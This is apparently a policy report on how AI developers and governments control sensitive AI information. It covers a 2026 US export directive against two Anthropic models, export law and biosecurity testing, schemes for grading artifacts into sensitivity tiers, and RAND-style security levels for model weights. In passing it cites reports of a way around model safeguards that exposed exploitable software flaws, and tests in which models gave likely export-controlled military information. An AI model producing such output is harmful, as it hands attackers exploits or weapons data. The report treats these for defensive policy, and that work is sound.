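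The second ground fits the directive badly. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual reason to worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using the provision against every foreign person. The first ground is not limited to listed countries, so it could support a broader order. The government would still have to show that a customer who uses the model over the internet has received an export.

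Accounts of the danger differ. Mayer Brown cites reports that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that let users discover unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. It adds that a demonstration had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The directive gave no specifics, so outsiders had no good way to tell which account was right.

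Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models that day for everybody, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Nationality may be a workable condition of access for a few hundred employees whose passports the company has checked, but it works poorly for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

On June 23 an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in federal court in Washington. The firm had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

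Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but it exempted no one for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. For the previous two weeks, the directive had shut out foreign staff who might have helped repair the safeguards that worried the government.

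Commerce withdrew the directive on June 30. S&P Global (2026) calls the result a partial reversal after roughly two and a half weeks of negotiations. The withdrawal may make it harder for Legion LegalTech to get a ruling, since courts generally avoid deciding disputes that have ended.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the officially voluntary path in Executive Order 14409. Rep. Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply equally to everyone.

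The advantage of a letter is speed. If the government had learned of a technique that let anybody attack a power grid with Fable 5, waiting months for a public rule would have been unreasonable. But the directive left other developers guessing which abilities or faults would bring them a letter too. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish a control in the temporary 0Y521 category. That approach would suit any restriction meant to outlast the emergency.

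In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, uses the case to warn that loose controls give adversaries military capabilities, while strict ones cut American companies' revenue and encourage foreign buyers to develop alternatives. He says this has already happened with night vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption. The harm from strict controls would be especially hard to justify if Anthropic was right that rival models could do the same things, because the restriction would have added very little security.

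### Whether remote access is a release

The directive depended on an unsettled point of law. Giving an employee the weights of a controlled model is probably a release of technology. But a customer of Fable 5 sends a prompt to Anthropic's servers and gets back an answer, without ever receiving the weights, the architecture or the source code.

BIS's earlier positions mostly favour the view that this is not a release. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access to technology does not reveal it. Advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026, took a similar approach to cloud services. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the bureau's position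 is that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on a US server, as long as they cannot download it and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Commerce could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, so access is nearly as good as a transfer. Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can reconstruct source code from object code with much effort, yet the EAR exclude object code from the deemed export rule. The analogy works well for a foreign customer in California but less well for a customer in Paris, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. A stronger argument for the Paris customer is that Anthropic sends only answers and keeps the model in the United States.

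Congress has also considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown infers that BIS would need new authority to do so. The bill is only modest evidence of this, because legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubts about powers an agency already has.

The November 2026 rule gives some further support to the older view. It requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another listed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. BIS restricted remote computing by controlling the hardware, without declaring each remote session to be an export. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn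 it. However, Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also made contestable claims about whether earlier data centre projects with remote Chinese customers were legal, so the bureau may be moving away from its previous opinions.

The government has a better argument if it focuses on a model's outputs. Harvard Law Review credits Alan Rozenshtein with suggesting that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop a controlled item. Because the user receives the answer, there would be no dispute about release. In tests described by Just Security, the Law Reform Institute examined publicly available models from four leading US developers with help from an expert on the State Department's arms export rules. Every model produced information likely to be controlled in at least one category of military equipment, without any tricks to get past its safeguards.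 The institute did not build the items to check whether the information was correct.

Many answers will fall outside export controls because they repeat published material. But a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published, much as Howard Morland did for the hydrogen bomb. An answer sent to one user is also not available to the public. Just Security argues that the company running a closed model would most likely count as the exporter. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be responsible even if a user tricked the model.

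This theory would justify blocking particular answers to particular people, but it would not have justified the June directive, which named two whole models and identified no controlled item that their answers would help anyone make. As the EAR is now worded, the argument that ordinary access is not a release seems clearly stronger, but a developer can't safely assume that none of its model's output is export-controlled.

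### How export rules can obstruct biosecurity testing

A test for dangerous biological knowledge is designed to elicit answers that export law may control. Evaluators then record those answers and discuss them with colleagues, many of whom are foreign. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons can therefore make those weapons harder to prevent.

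Two sets of rules may apply. The EAR cover proprietary information on how to produce agents such as Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes, along with the technical data needed to make them. A test of whether a model can help produce ricin may come under the EAR, while one about weaponising anthrax may come under ITAR. Both exempt public information, but a company's confidential test results generally don't qualify.

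The citizenship of each reader then determines who may see a controlled result:

| Reader of the result | If the EAR apply | If ITAR applies |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen in the United States | No export licence | No export authorisation |
| National of an Australia Group country | Often no licence | State Department authorisation |
| National of another country | Usually a BIS licence | State Department authorisation |
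| Foreign government agency working on biodefence with the US or an ally | Possibly a licence exception, for official use | State Department authorisation |

The Australia Group's 43 members, which include most Western allies, cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The EAR's treatment of members makes many ordinary cases easy, such as a British evaluator reading about ricin production. ITAR is much stricter. Its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

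A first licence or authorisation can take a month or more, but developers often want to finish an evaluation within weeks. SecureBio, for example, had only 22 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. If SecureBio had applied on the first day for a licence to share controlled results with a foreign specialist, it could easily still have been waiting when the model was released.

According to Bloomfield and colleagues, this leaves a developer three choices: delay the product while competitors go ahead, restrict the test to Americans and lose some of the best experts, or share the results and risk penalties. Improving a safeguard can raise the same problem as testing it, since the staff who do the work may need to see what got through.

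The EAR also forbid US persons anywhere to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think an honest safety test should not count, but they worry that researchers will avoid useful work because BIS has not explicitly said so.

The obstacle is real but probably affects some tests more than others. Both agencies can issue authorisations lasting several years, so a developer that works repeatedly with the same foreign experts can complete most of the paperwork before a model is ready. The delay matters more when a company needs a new specialist at the last moment, or when a test unexpectedly falls under ITAR. Bloomfield and colleagues do not name any evaluation that a company cancelled because it lacked a licence. Their best evidence of practical trouble is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI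 listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general authorisations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

They propose two remedies. BIS and the State Department would first issue guidance that explains which licences to use, sets guaranteed response times and confirms that genuine safety testing does not breach the rules on US persons. The agencies would then create an EAR exception and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organisations. Both could be limited to foreign experts from low-risk countries and require staff screening, records the government can inspect and periodic audits. They also want the agencies to address chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which developers usually run at the same time.

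The exemptions seem well designed because they would replace case-by-case decisions about disclosures with approval of the organisation and its precautions. They would also leave the ordinary controls in place for everyone else. The main drawback is that more people would see detailed results, so the screening and audits would have to work.

Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that export law gives developers a reason to test. If a public model sends controlled biological information to a foreign user, the developer may be liable for the export. It can reduce that risk by finding the dangerous answers before release. Strict civil liability strengthens this incentive, since ignorance is no defence. But a test also creates a record of what the developer knew, which could hurt it in a later criminal case. A safe harbour for testing would preserve the incentive to test while removing much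 of the reason not to.

The request for guidance still appears to be unanswered. The changes that BIS summarised in its November 2026 rule concern chips, data centres, chip factories and the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, and include no exemption for safety tests. Within two weeks of the original restriction, Commerce's second letter to Anthropic exempted foreign employees and selected partners, but it applied only to that company's model, so other evaluators could not rely on it.

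## Choosing criteria and the number of tiers

If neither secrecy law nor export law sets a tier, the developer has to choose one. A US official who classifies a document mainly considers damage to national security. A developer also has to consider harm to its customers, help to its rivals, and what regulators and other developers could do with the information. Six questions cover most of these considerations.

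When a one-page note describes a prompt that makes a model ignore its safeguards, the person labeling it should first consider how much the note would add to what is already public. If people are trading the same prompt on a forum, restricting the note protects very little. The labeler should compare the note with what a determined reader could assemble from open sources, as Howard Morland did, rather than with what a single search turns up.

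A tier should also depend on who could use the material and how much harm could result. Anyone can type a prompt, but a training recipe only helps someone with a great deal of computing power. US agencies grade harm as limited, serious, or "severe or catastrophic", and the top grade includes loss of life. A developer that uses this scale should count harm to the public as well as to itself.

The criteria for assigning a tier include whether the damage from a leak can be undone and how quickly the item loses its value to an attacker. For example, nobody can recall a leaked note describing a prompt that attackers could use, but the developer may be able to block the prompt in an afternoon. Once the block works, the note loses most of its value to an attacker.

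The last question is what is lost if overseers or other developers never see the item. The same prompt may work on other companies' models, and a regulator can't assess a fix it doesn't know about. Government secrecy rules mostly don't consider this loss. Under the Obama administration's Executive Order 13526, officials presume that information meeting the harm test needs protection, and an agency head weighs the public interest in disclosure only in "exceptional cases". That default suits war plans better than safety findings, which outsiders routinely need.

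### Three ways to combine the answers

The simplest rule is to let the highest score decide. NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), known as FIPS 199, applies this rule to the unclassified systems of US agencies. For each type of information, an agency rates the impact of losing confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. For each of the three, the agency then gives a computer system the highest rating among the information it holds, called the "high water mark". In one of NIST's examples, a purchasing system is rated moderate for confidentiality because it holds contract information rated moderate, even though its routine paperwork is rated low.

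Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, extend the rule from types of information to criteria. They sort AI systems into three tiers of public access by capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field of use, and a combined measure of purpose and demonstrated safety:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

Under this formula, a developer can't offset a dangerous capability by declaring an educational purpose. The formula is also quick to apply and easy to check.

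Taking the maximum score works less well on the six questions, because most of them describe conditions that must hold together. Disclosure does harm only if the information is new, somebody can use it, and the result is bad, but under this rule any one of these is enough for a high label. Adding criteria also pushes labels upwards. An item with a 20% chance of a top score on each of five independent questions has a 67% chance of landing in the top tier. The rule also can't account for the harm of withholding, because a high score on that question should loosen the label.

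A weighted sum gives each answer a score x and a weight w, and adds up the products, S = Σwx. It uses all the answers, but it lets them offset one another when they shouldn't. Suppose a developer scores five questions from 0 to 3 with equal weights. A file that every attacker already has gets 0 for novelty but could get 3 on each of the other questions. It would then score 12 out of 15, although disclosing it again would have no effect. Several mild answers can also offset a catastrophic one. The weights look technical, but choosing them involves most of the value judgements, such as how much a company's competitive position counts against other people's safety.

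The third method compares D, the expected harm of disclosing an item to a group of readers, with W, the expected harm of withholding it from them. The harm of disclosure can be written as D = n × p × h, where h is the damage if someone misuses the item, p is the chance that someone does, and n is the fraction of that damage that would not have happened anyway. If the item adds nothing to what is public, n and D are both zero. If D is greater than W, the developer should withhold the item from those readers. With several tiers, the developer tightens the label one step at a time, as long as each step prevents more disclosure harm than it adds in withholding harm.

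This is the only one of the three that addresses the right question, but it needs numbers that nobody has. Raising p from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand multiplies D by ten, and the evidence will rarely show which value is right. Disclosure also tends to hurt the developer, while secrecy hurts other people, so the developer's estimates will probably be biased towards secrecy. The difference D − W also doesn't show how much is at stake. It is zero for an item with D and W both at 1,000 and for one with both at 1, but the first deserves far more care over who sees it.

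A sensible compromise is to use the high-water mark across separate kinds of harm, such as misuse, theft by rivals and loss of privacy, and to estimate D and W only when outsiders have a strong claim to the item or someone disputes its label. Weighted sums seem most useful for deciding which labels to review first.

### Harmless parts and sensitive wholes

Items that are harmless separately can be sensitive together, which is known as the aggregation problem. A developer's release calendar, staff holiday rota and log of filter updates might each be harmless, but someone with all three could work out when a new model will have weak filters and few people watching. The high-water mark does not account for this, because the maximum of three low scores is still low.

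In NIST's power plant example, managers correct for something similar. The plant's control system holds sensor readings, whose disclosure would do no harm, and routine paperwork, whose disclosure would do little. The high-water mark for confidentiality is therefore low, but the managers raise the rating to moderate because a breach could also expose how the system itself works.

Two government tests address whether combining data makes it more sensitive. The *Data Classification Standard* (2025) from VITA, Virginia's state IT agency, reserves the label "Public" for data that can't lead to negative consequences "on its own or when combined". Taken literally, this excludes almost all data, because nobody can foresee every combination. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that the separate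 items don't reveal and that meets the usual harm test. The order's test is better for a developer because the person who wants the stricter label has to name the relationship.

Conversely, part of a sensitive item may deserve a lower label than the whole. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that an attacker who controls one component of an AI asset typically gains a weaker capability over the entire asset. One fragment of a weights file will not run, but the developer still has to watch for someone collecting the fragments.

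A more common problem in offices is that a single sensitive paragraph raises the label of a forty-page report, and the label then spreads to documents that quote the report. Under the executive order, anyone who draws on several classified sources must apply the longest secrecy period among them, so a sentence from one source can keep a summary classified for decades.

The remedy is portion marking, in which the writer labels each paragraph, table or figure. The front page shows the highest label, but a reader with less access can still receive the portions with lower labels. The order requires agencies to indicate which portions of a document are classified. When the secret part is small, they must also, whenever practicable, move it to a separate addendum or prepare a version that more people can read. SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra would be easy to divide this way, with the refusal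 rates in the body and the logs of successful attempts in an addendum.

Portion marking takes time and gives people more judgements to get wrong. In 2006 GAO examined 111 classified documents from five Defense Department offices. It questioned the classification of 29 and found at least one marking error in 92. Many of its questions arose because a document treated similar information in different ways, according to a GAO explanation quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. GAO did not draw a random sample, so these rates may not hold for the whole department. Even so, writers probably need a guide with worked examples before they start marking paragraphs.

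### How many tiers people can apply

People disagree even when they have only two labels. In *Sensitive Information Detection* (2020), three annotators marked 1,073 sentences from lawsuit documents about Monsanto as sensitive or not, after an introduction to the case and a workshop. All three agreed on only 66% of the sentences.

Two attorneys did better in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records* (2020). They judged whether 447 passages fell under an exemption from disclosure, and agreed on 372, or 83%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

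κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.83, and p_e is the agreement expected from how often each attorney used each label, about 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. For the three annotators, kappa was 0.33.

Of the attorneys' 75 disagreements, 69 went in the same direction, and many involved "talking points" prepared for officials' public appearances. After discussion, the attorneys agreed on every passage. One written rule about talking points would probably have prevented many of the disagreements.

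Graded scales are no easier to apply consistently. Security analysts use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to calculate a severity from 0 to 10 for software flaws. A formula can make a score look more exact, but it doesn't ensure that people agree on what to enter. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) surveyed 196 of the system's users and found that they rated parts of the score inconsistently, even for widespread types of flaw. In a follow-up with 59 participants, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws from the main study. *On the Unreliability of Bug Severity Data* (2015) found duplicate reports of the same software bug with different severity labels.

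None of these studies had the same people label the same items on both a short and a long scale, so they can't show which number of tiers is best. They do give a reason to keep the number small, since people can disagree at every extra boundary. With too few tiers, however, unlike items end up sharing a label. After Britain cut its tiers to three, it soon needed the extra OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE marking, and *RA-2 Security Categorization*, a copy of a NIST security control, describes splitting high-impact systems into low-high, moderate-high and high-high.

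Virginia has only four labels in its basic scale, plus a dozen others for particular kinds of material, such as tax records, medical information and intellectual property. This is a good model for developers. A new tier is worth having only if it changes who may see an item or how they must handle it. A compartment is enough to keep one team's work from another, and a separate tag can record why an item is restricted, such as public safety or trade secrecy. Three restricted tiers plus a public one are probably enough for most developers.

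### Who labels, who checks, and when the label expires

The person who creates an artifact usually understands it best and should propose the label, using a written guide. Someone outside the product team should check all labels in the top tier and a sample of the rest. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements for AI systems. Developers can assign tiers themselves, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry more authority but are slow and coarse. The third option, which Toh and Jain prefer, is an independent evaluation body. Such a body couldn't label every memo a company writes, but it could approve the guide and choose which labels to inspect.

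A later audit of labels is much less useful if the people who applied them choose the files. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Reports Show the Good and Bad in Agency Classification Procedures* (2006), GAO faulted the Defense Department's lack of oversight but praised the Energy Department for its training, guidance and "rigorous oversight". Even at Energy, GAO found that inspectors at some sites could only review documents from collections that local officials had selected.

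Software can help reviewers classify large numbers of documents, but its wrong suggestions can make them less accurate. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports trials with trained document reviewers at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In a trial with seven reviewers and full-length documents, correct suggestions from a rule-based program doubled their accuracy on classified documents and cut the time they took by 42%. In an earlier trial with fourteen reviewers and single paragraphs, a machine-learning program sometimes wrongly suggested that classified text was unclassified. When an explanation accompanied the wrong suggestion, reviewers caught 25% fewer of the classified paragraphs than they did without help. Wrong suggestions without an explanation caused no significant drop.

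The samples are small, but the pattern is worrying because a persuasive explanation made people less likely to notice the most dangerous kind of mistake. A developer could reduce the risk by having reviewers record their own label before seeing the program's suggestion. The developer could also let the program flag items for stricter treatment but require a person to approve lowering any label.

When US officials are unsure which classification level applies, they must choose the lower one. Toh and Jain would allow the opposite for AI systems, so that a system that has not yet demonstrated its safety could be provisionally placed a tier higher until its developer supplies the evidence. For everything except model weights, erring upwards is reasonable only if the stricter label expires soon, because a provisional label without a deadline tends to become permanent.

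Every label therefore needs an expiry date or event. Executive Order 13526 requires one, with a default of ten years and normally a maximum of 25, and forbids indefinite classification. Ten years is much too long for most AI information. "Until the fix is live, or 30 days" would suit a flaw in a safeguard, and "until someone publishes the method, or one year" might suit a training recipe. The label should also name the person who chose it and briefly state why, as the order requires, so that a reviewer can test the reason.

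Expiry shouldn't mean automatic release from the top tier. *Classification Errors in Critical Information Systems* (2026) recounts a large declassification review at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory between 1971 and 1976, in which officials mistakenly released several documents containing sensitive weapons information. Putting information back under restriction is error-prone too. *Archives Study*, from the US press freedom group RCFP, reports on a National Archives audit of more than 1,300 documents that agencies had declassified and then withdrawn. The withdrawal was inappropriate for 24% of them and questionable for another 12%. A reasonable compromise is to let labels in the lower tiers lapse by default but require someone to decide before anything leaves the top tier.

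### Six artifacts from an invented developer

Tarnbrook, an invented developer, has four tiers, and all the numbers that follow are illustrative. Tier 0 is public. Tier 1 is open to all staff and to outside overseers who have signed a confidentiality agreement. Tier 2 is open only to those staff and overseers whose work requires the item, and tier 3 only to named people in a compartment. Tarnbrook scores each artifact from 0 to 3 on the first five questions, with higher scores favouring restriction, and uses the highest score to set the tier.

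| Artifact | New to the public | Usable for harm | Damage | Hard to undo | Slow to age | High-water tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of its main model | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Training recipe | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Customer-service training data | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Hacking test questions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Report of an unfixed safeguard flaw | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
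| Summary of test results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The customer-service data is in the same tier as the model weights only because nobody could retract it after a leak, even though the leak would do little damage. Adding the scores with equal weighting would work little better, giving the data 9 points and the training recipe 10.

For the expected-harm rule, Tarnbrook estimates D, the harm if the item were public, and W, the harm if only the compartment ever saw it. It assumes that tier 1 leaves 20% of D and incurs 20% of W, tier 2 leaves 5% of D and incurs 50% of W, and tier 3 leaves 1% of D and incurs all of W. For the flaw report, D is 300 and W is 60. The total harm is 300 in tier 0, 72 in tier 1 (60 + 12), 45 in tier 2 (15 + 30) and 63 in tier 3 (3 + 60), so tier 2 is best. Setting the totals for neighbouring tiers equal gives the cut-offs. An item moves from tier 0 to tier 1 when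 D/W passes 0.25, to tier 2 at 2, and to tier 3 at 12.5.

| Artifact | D | W | D/W | Expected-harm tier | High-water tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of its main model | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 3 | 3 |
| Training recipe | 150 | 10 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Customer-service training data | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Hacking test questions | 30 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Report of an unfixed safeguard flaw | 300 | 60 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
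| Summary of test results | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rules assign the same tier to three artifacts. The other three get looser labels under the expected-harm rule, mostly because they are useful to outsiders. Once Tarnbrook fixes the flaw, D for that report might fall to 6 and W to 40, and the report could become public. Small changes in these guesses can change an artifact's tier. If Tarnbrook raised W for the training recipe from 10 to 13, the recipe would drop to tier 2, and nobody could say with confidence which guess was right.

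Suppose an employee puts all six files in one folder with a single label. The folder is tier 3 under both the high-water mark and expected harm. The separate values of D add up to 1,492, and Tarnbrook might add 200 because a thief could do more with the weights, the recipe and the flaw report together than with each alone. The values of W add up to 118, so D/W is about 14.

With separate labels under the expected-harm rule, the six files had a total expected harm of about 89, with 32 from disclosure and 57 from withholding. In the tier 3 folder, disclosure harm falls to 17 but withholding harm rises to 118, for a total of 135. The engineers who need the flaw report can't open it, and the public never sees the summary. If the employee instead opened the folder to everyone entitled to the customer-service data, the total would be 362, nearly all of it from exposing the weights, the recipe and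 the flaw. Tarnbrook should move the files back to separate folders, each with its own label.

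## Protecting model weights and training methods

Sensitivity labels set which staff may see an item but don't prevent theft, so a developer also has to decide how capable an attacker its defences should stop. Most public work on this builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out five classes of attacker and the protection that would probably stop each one.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It sorted attackers by the people, time and money behind an operation, then listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights. It included a method if attackers had used it in the real world, or if enough experts said it existed or was likely to exist. The experts estimated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. RAND then grouped defences into five cumulative levels,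 SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Scale of the operation | Main protection it adds for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Ordinary precautions such as multifactor login and encrypted disks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy opening | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers and off every laptop |
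| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Staff use the weights through interfaces that resist copying, and nobody can reach them alone |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Isolated weights, hardened data centres and far fewer points to attack |
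| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | Networks with no outside connection and physical limits on how fast data can leave |

RAND defines its higher security levels (SLs) more cautiously. An SL1 system can "likely" stop amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. SL3 covers both a gang with no access and an employee with extensive access, because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

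RAND concentrated on weights partly because a stolen copy is cheap to use. It cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to generate about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than most artifacts, because the files are terabytes in size and most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file.

The numbered levels are less precise than they look. They rest on expert judgement, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the routes. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say, the lists of measures in both RAND scales are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Two companies could therefore honestly claim SL3 with quite different protections.

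### Why training methods need compartments

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They used ratings from 20 experts to compare how feasible each attack seemed with how well the proposed defences would stop it. They list 44 attack routes, six of which are new, mostly because people can talk about an insight or read it off a screen. They call the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5 and the insight levels ISL1 to ISL5.

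A physical limit on outgoing data protects model weights better than training methods, because weights files are much larger. If a developer restricts a connection to one megabit per second, a two-terabyte weights file would take about six months to transfer, giving the security team plenty of time to notice, while a ten-page memo describing the training recipe would take less than a second.

Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that underlies most language models, is compact enough to leak in a casual conversation. Engineers and IT staff often need to know a technique to apply it, which makes access hard to limit. A newer problem is that an AI coding assistant with broad access to the company's code may reveal one team's methods to another.

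The SL2 rule that weights stay on servers therefore has no real equivalent for know-how. A developer can't keep a method in one place, but it can limit how much of it any one person or device holds, so compartments, like the one that kept the full recipe from Dr. Chen, become the main tool.

At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. This takes little effort and suits a level meant to defend against opportunistic outsiders. ISL2 also protects whistleblowers, so that need-to-know rules don't keep employees from reporting problems.

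At ISL3, security measures have to stop an employee who has decided to steal, which informal habits can't do. The developer needs to document each compartment, list its members and have software block transfers across its boundary. The software can only block files that are marked as sensitive, so ISL3 introduces formal data classification. The labels also show staff where the boundaries are. Staff start to notice the restrictions at this level because they can no longer use their own devices for AI research or plug in removable storage.

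Under RAND's option of level 4 security for weights and level 2 for insights (ISL2), a developer would keep its weights in isolated systems that should withstand most state hacking, while its researchers could still travel freely and discuss methods within their teams. This is a sensible choice if the likely thief cannot train a large model, but a poor one against a state with its own data centres and engineers. The training methods would also be vulnerable to the company's own staff, since ISL2 is not designed to stop insiders.

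Protecting training methods but not weights makes much less sense than the reverse, because the insight levels add to the protection of weights, and a thief can sometimes infer a developer's methods from the weights.

### What ISL4 and ISL5 cost researchers

At ISL4, researchers may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. They must follow strict rules on foreign travel, report relationships, and submit publications for review. Guards screen them as they leave secure rooms, which have no wireless internet. They can't use AI coding assistants that run on outside servers. The security team may also plant false information in documents to trace leaks, which could also mislead honest colleagues.

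Some of the protection at this level is technical and less intrusive. For example, the operating system separates compartments so that even an administrator in one can't read files in another. If a foreign intelligence service places an agent on the staff, the agent should get secrets from only one compartment.

ISL5 requires researchers to do all work on protected insights at approved sites, possibly with living quarters attached, and to pass vetting comparable to a government clearance. Nobody may belong to more than one of the top compartments. The compartment rule probably harms research the most. If an improvement depends on combining a new data selection method with a new training algorithm, the rule may prevent any one researcher from knowing both.

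RAND's experts disagreed about whether these measures are worthwhile. Some from conventional cybersecurity doubted the value of soundproofed rooms and shielding against stray electronic signals, while most from intelligence considered them essential against states. In the debate over productivity, the two sides largely agreed on the facts, and neither denied that strong security was expensive or that the threat was real. More evidence about attacks may therefore not resolve the disagreement. The choice depends on how much harm the loss of a particular insight would do, and a sensitivity tier records that judgement.

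### The SL5 standard

RAND's levels describe what a secure developer would look like, but not what an engineer should build first. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) begin to address that for the top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists chip providers, data centre operators and decision-makers at AI companies among the task force's participants.

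The draft covers models that a developer has designated as needing SL5, the data going into those models, their outputs, and research and software that would help an adversary build comparable models. It aims to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality. The draft is meant for a company close to automating AI research, whose models are worth more for the work they do internally than for what customers pay to use them.

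The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no outside connection, where most research takes place. It contains "weight enclaves", the only systems that handle the protected weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. If other defences fail, a physical limit on outgoing data should still keep the weights from getting out.

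Version 0.1, dated March 2026, deliberately leaves out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would need. It concentrates on those that take years to prepare:

| Control | Why it takes so long |
|---|---|
| Buildings | Walls, power supplies and shielding have to meet intelligence-agency standards, which a developer can't easily add later |
| AI chips | Manufacturers need years to design in features that protect weights even from the computer hosting the chip |
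| Staff | A company has to set up vetting, continuous monitoring and specially cleared custodians |
| Suppliers | Someone has to inspect components and assess manufacturers, including subcontractors |

Current chips leave gaps in the protection of model weights. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and commercial designs generally assume that nobody will physically attack the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists securing weights against the most capable attackers among the hardest problems in AI security and suggests building protection into hardware.

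The draft also defines five "sensitivity levels" for staff, which determine how thoroughly a company vets and monitors people based on what they can access. Only people at the fifth level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times.

Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Preparation would begin now, but the heaviest restrictions would wait until a developer needed them. This seems a sound way to handle uncertainty, but the date may be too late for the draft's main use. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that models might autonomously build their successors within one or two years.

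The two RAND studies also leave large questions open. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an adversary has poisoned. If long-distance links between enclaves prove impossible to secure, developers might have to carry large transfers on encrypted disks, which could rule out training one model across several sites. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who worked on both RAND studies, proposes a national effort to reach that level, which would at least involve the government.

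### Security levels in developers' frameworks

Developers have mostly tied the security of weights to what a model can do. The three leading American ones do this in different ways.

| Developer | Capability | Security attached to it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | The company's "ASL-3 protections" |
| Anthropic | A substitute for scarce experts in novel weapons | At least ASL-3 protections, with roughly SL4 recommended for the industry |
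| Anthropic | Automated or dramatically faster AI research | Research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, with roughly SL4 recommended for the industry |
| Google | Severe harm through weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Level 2+ |
| Google | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Level 3 |
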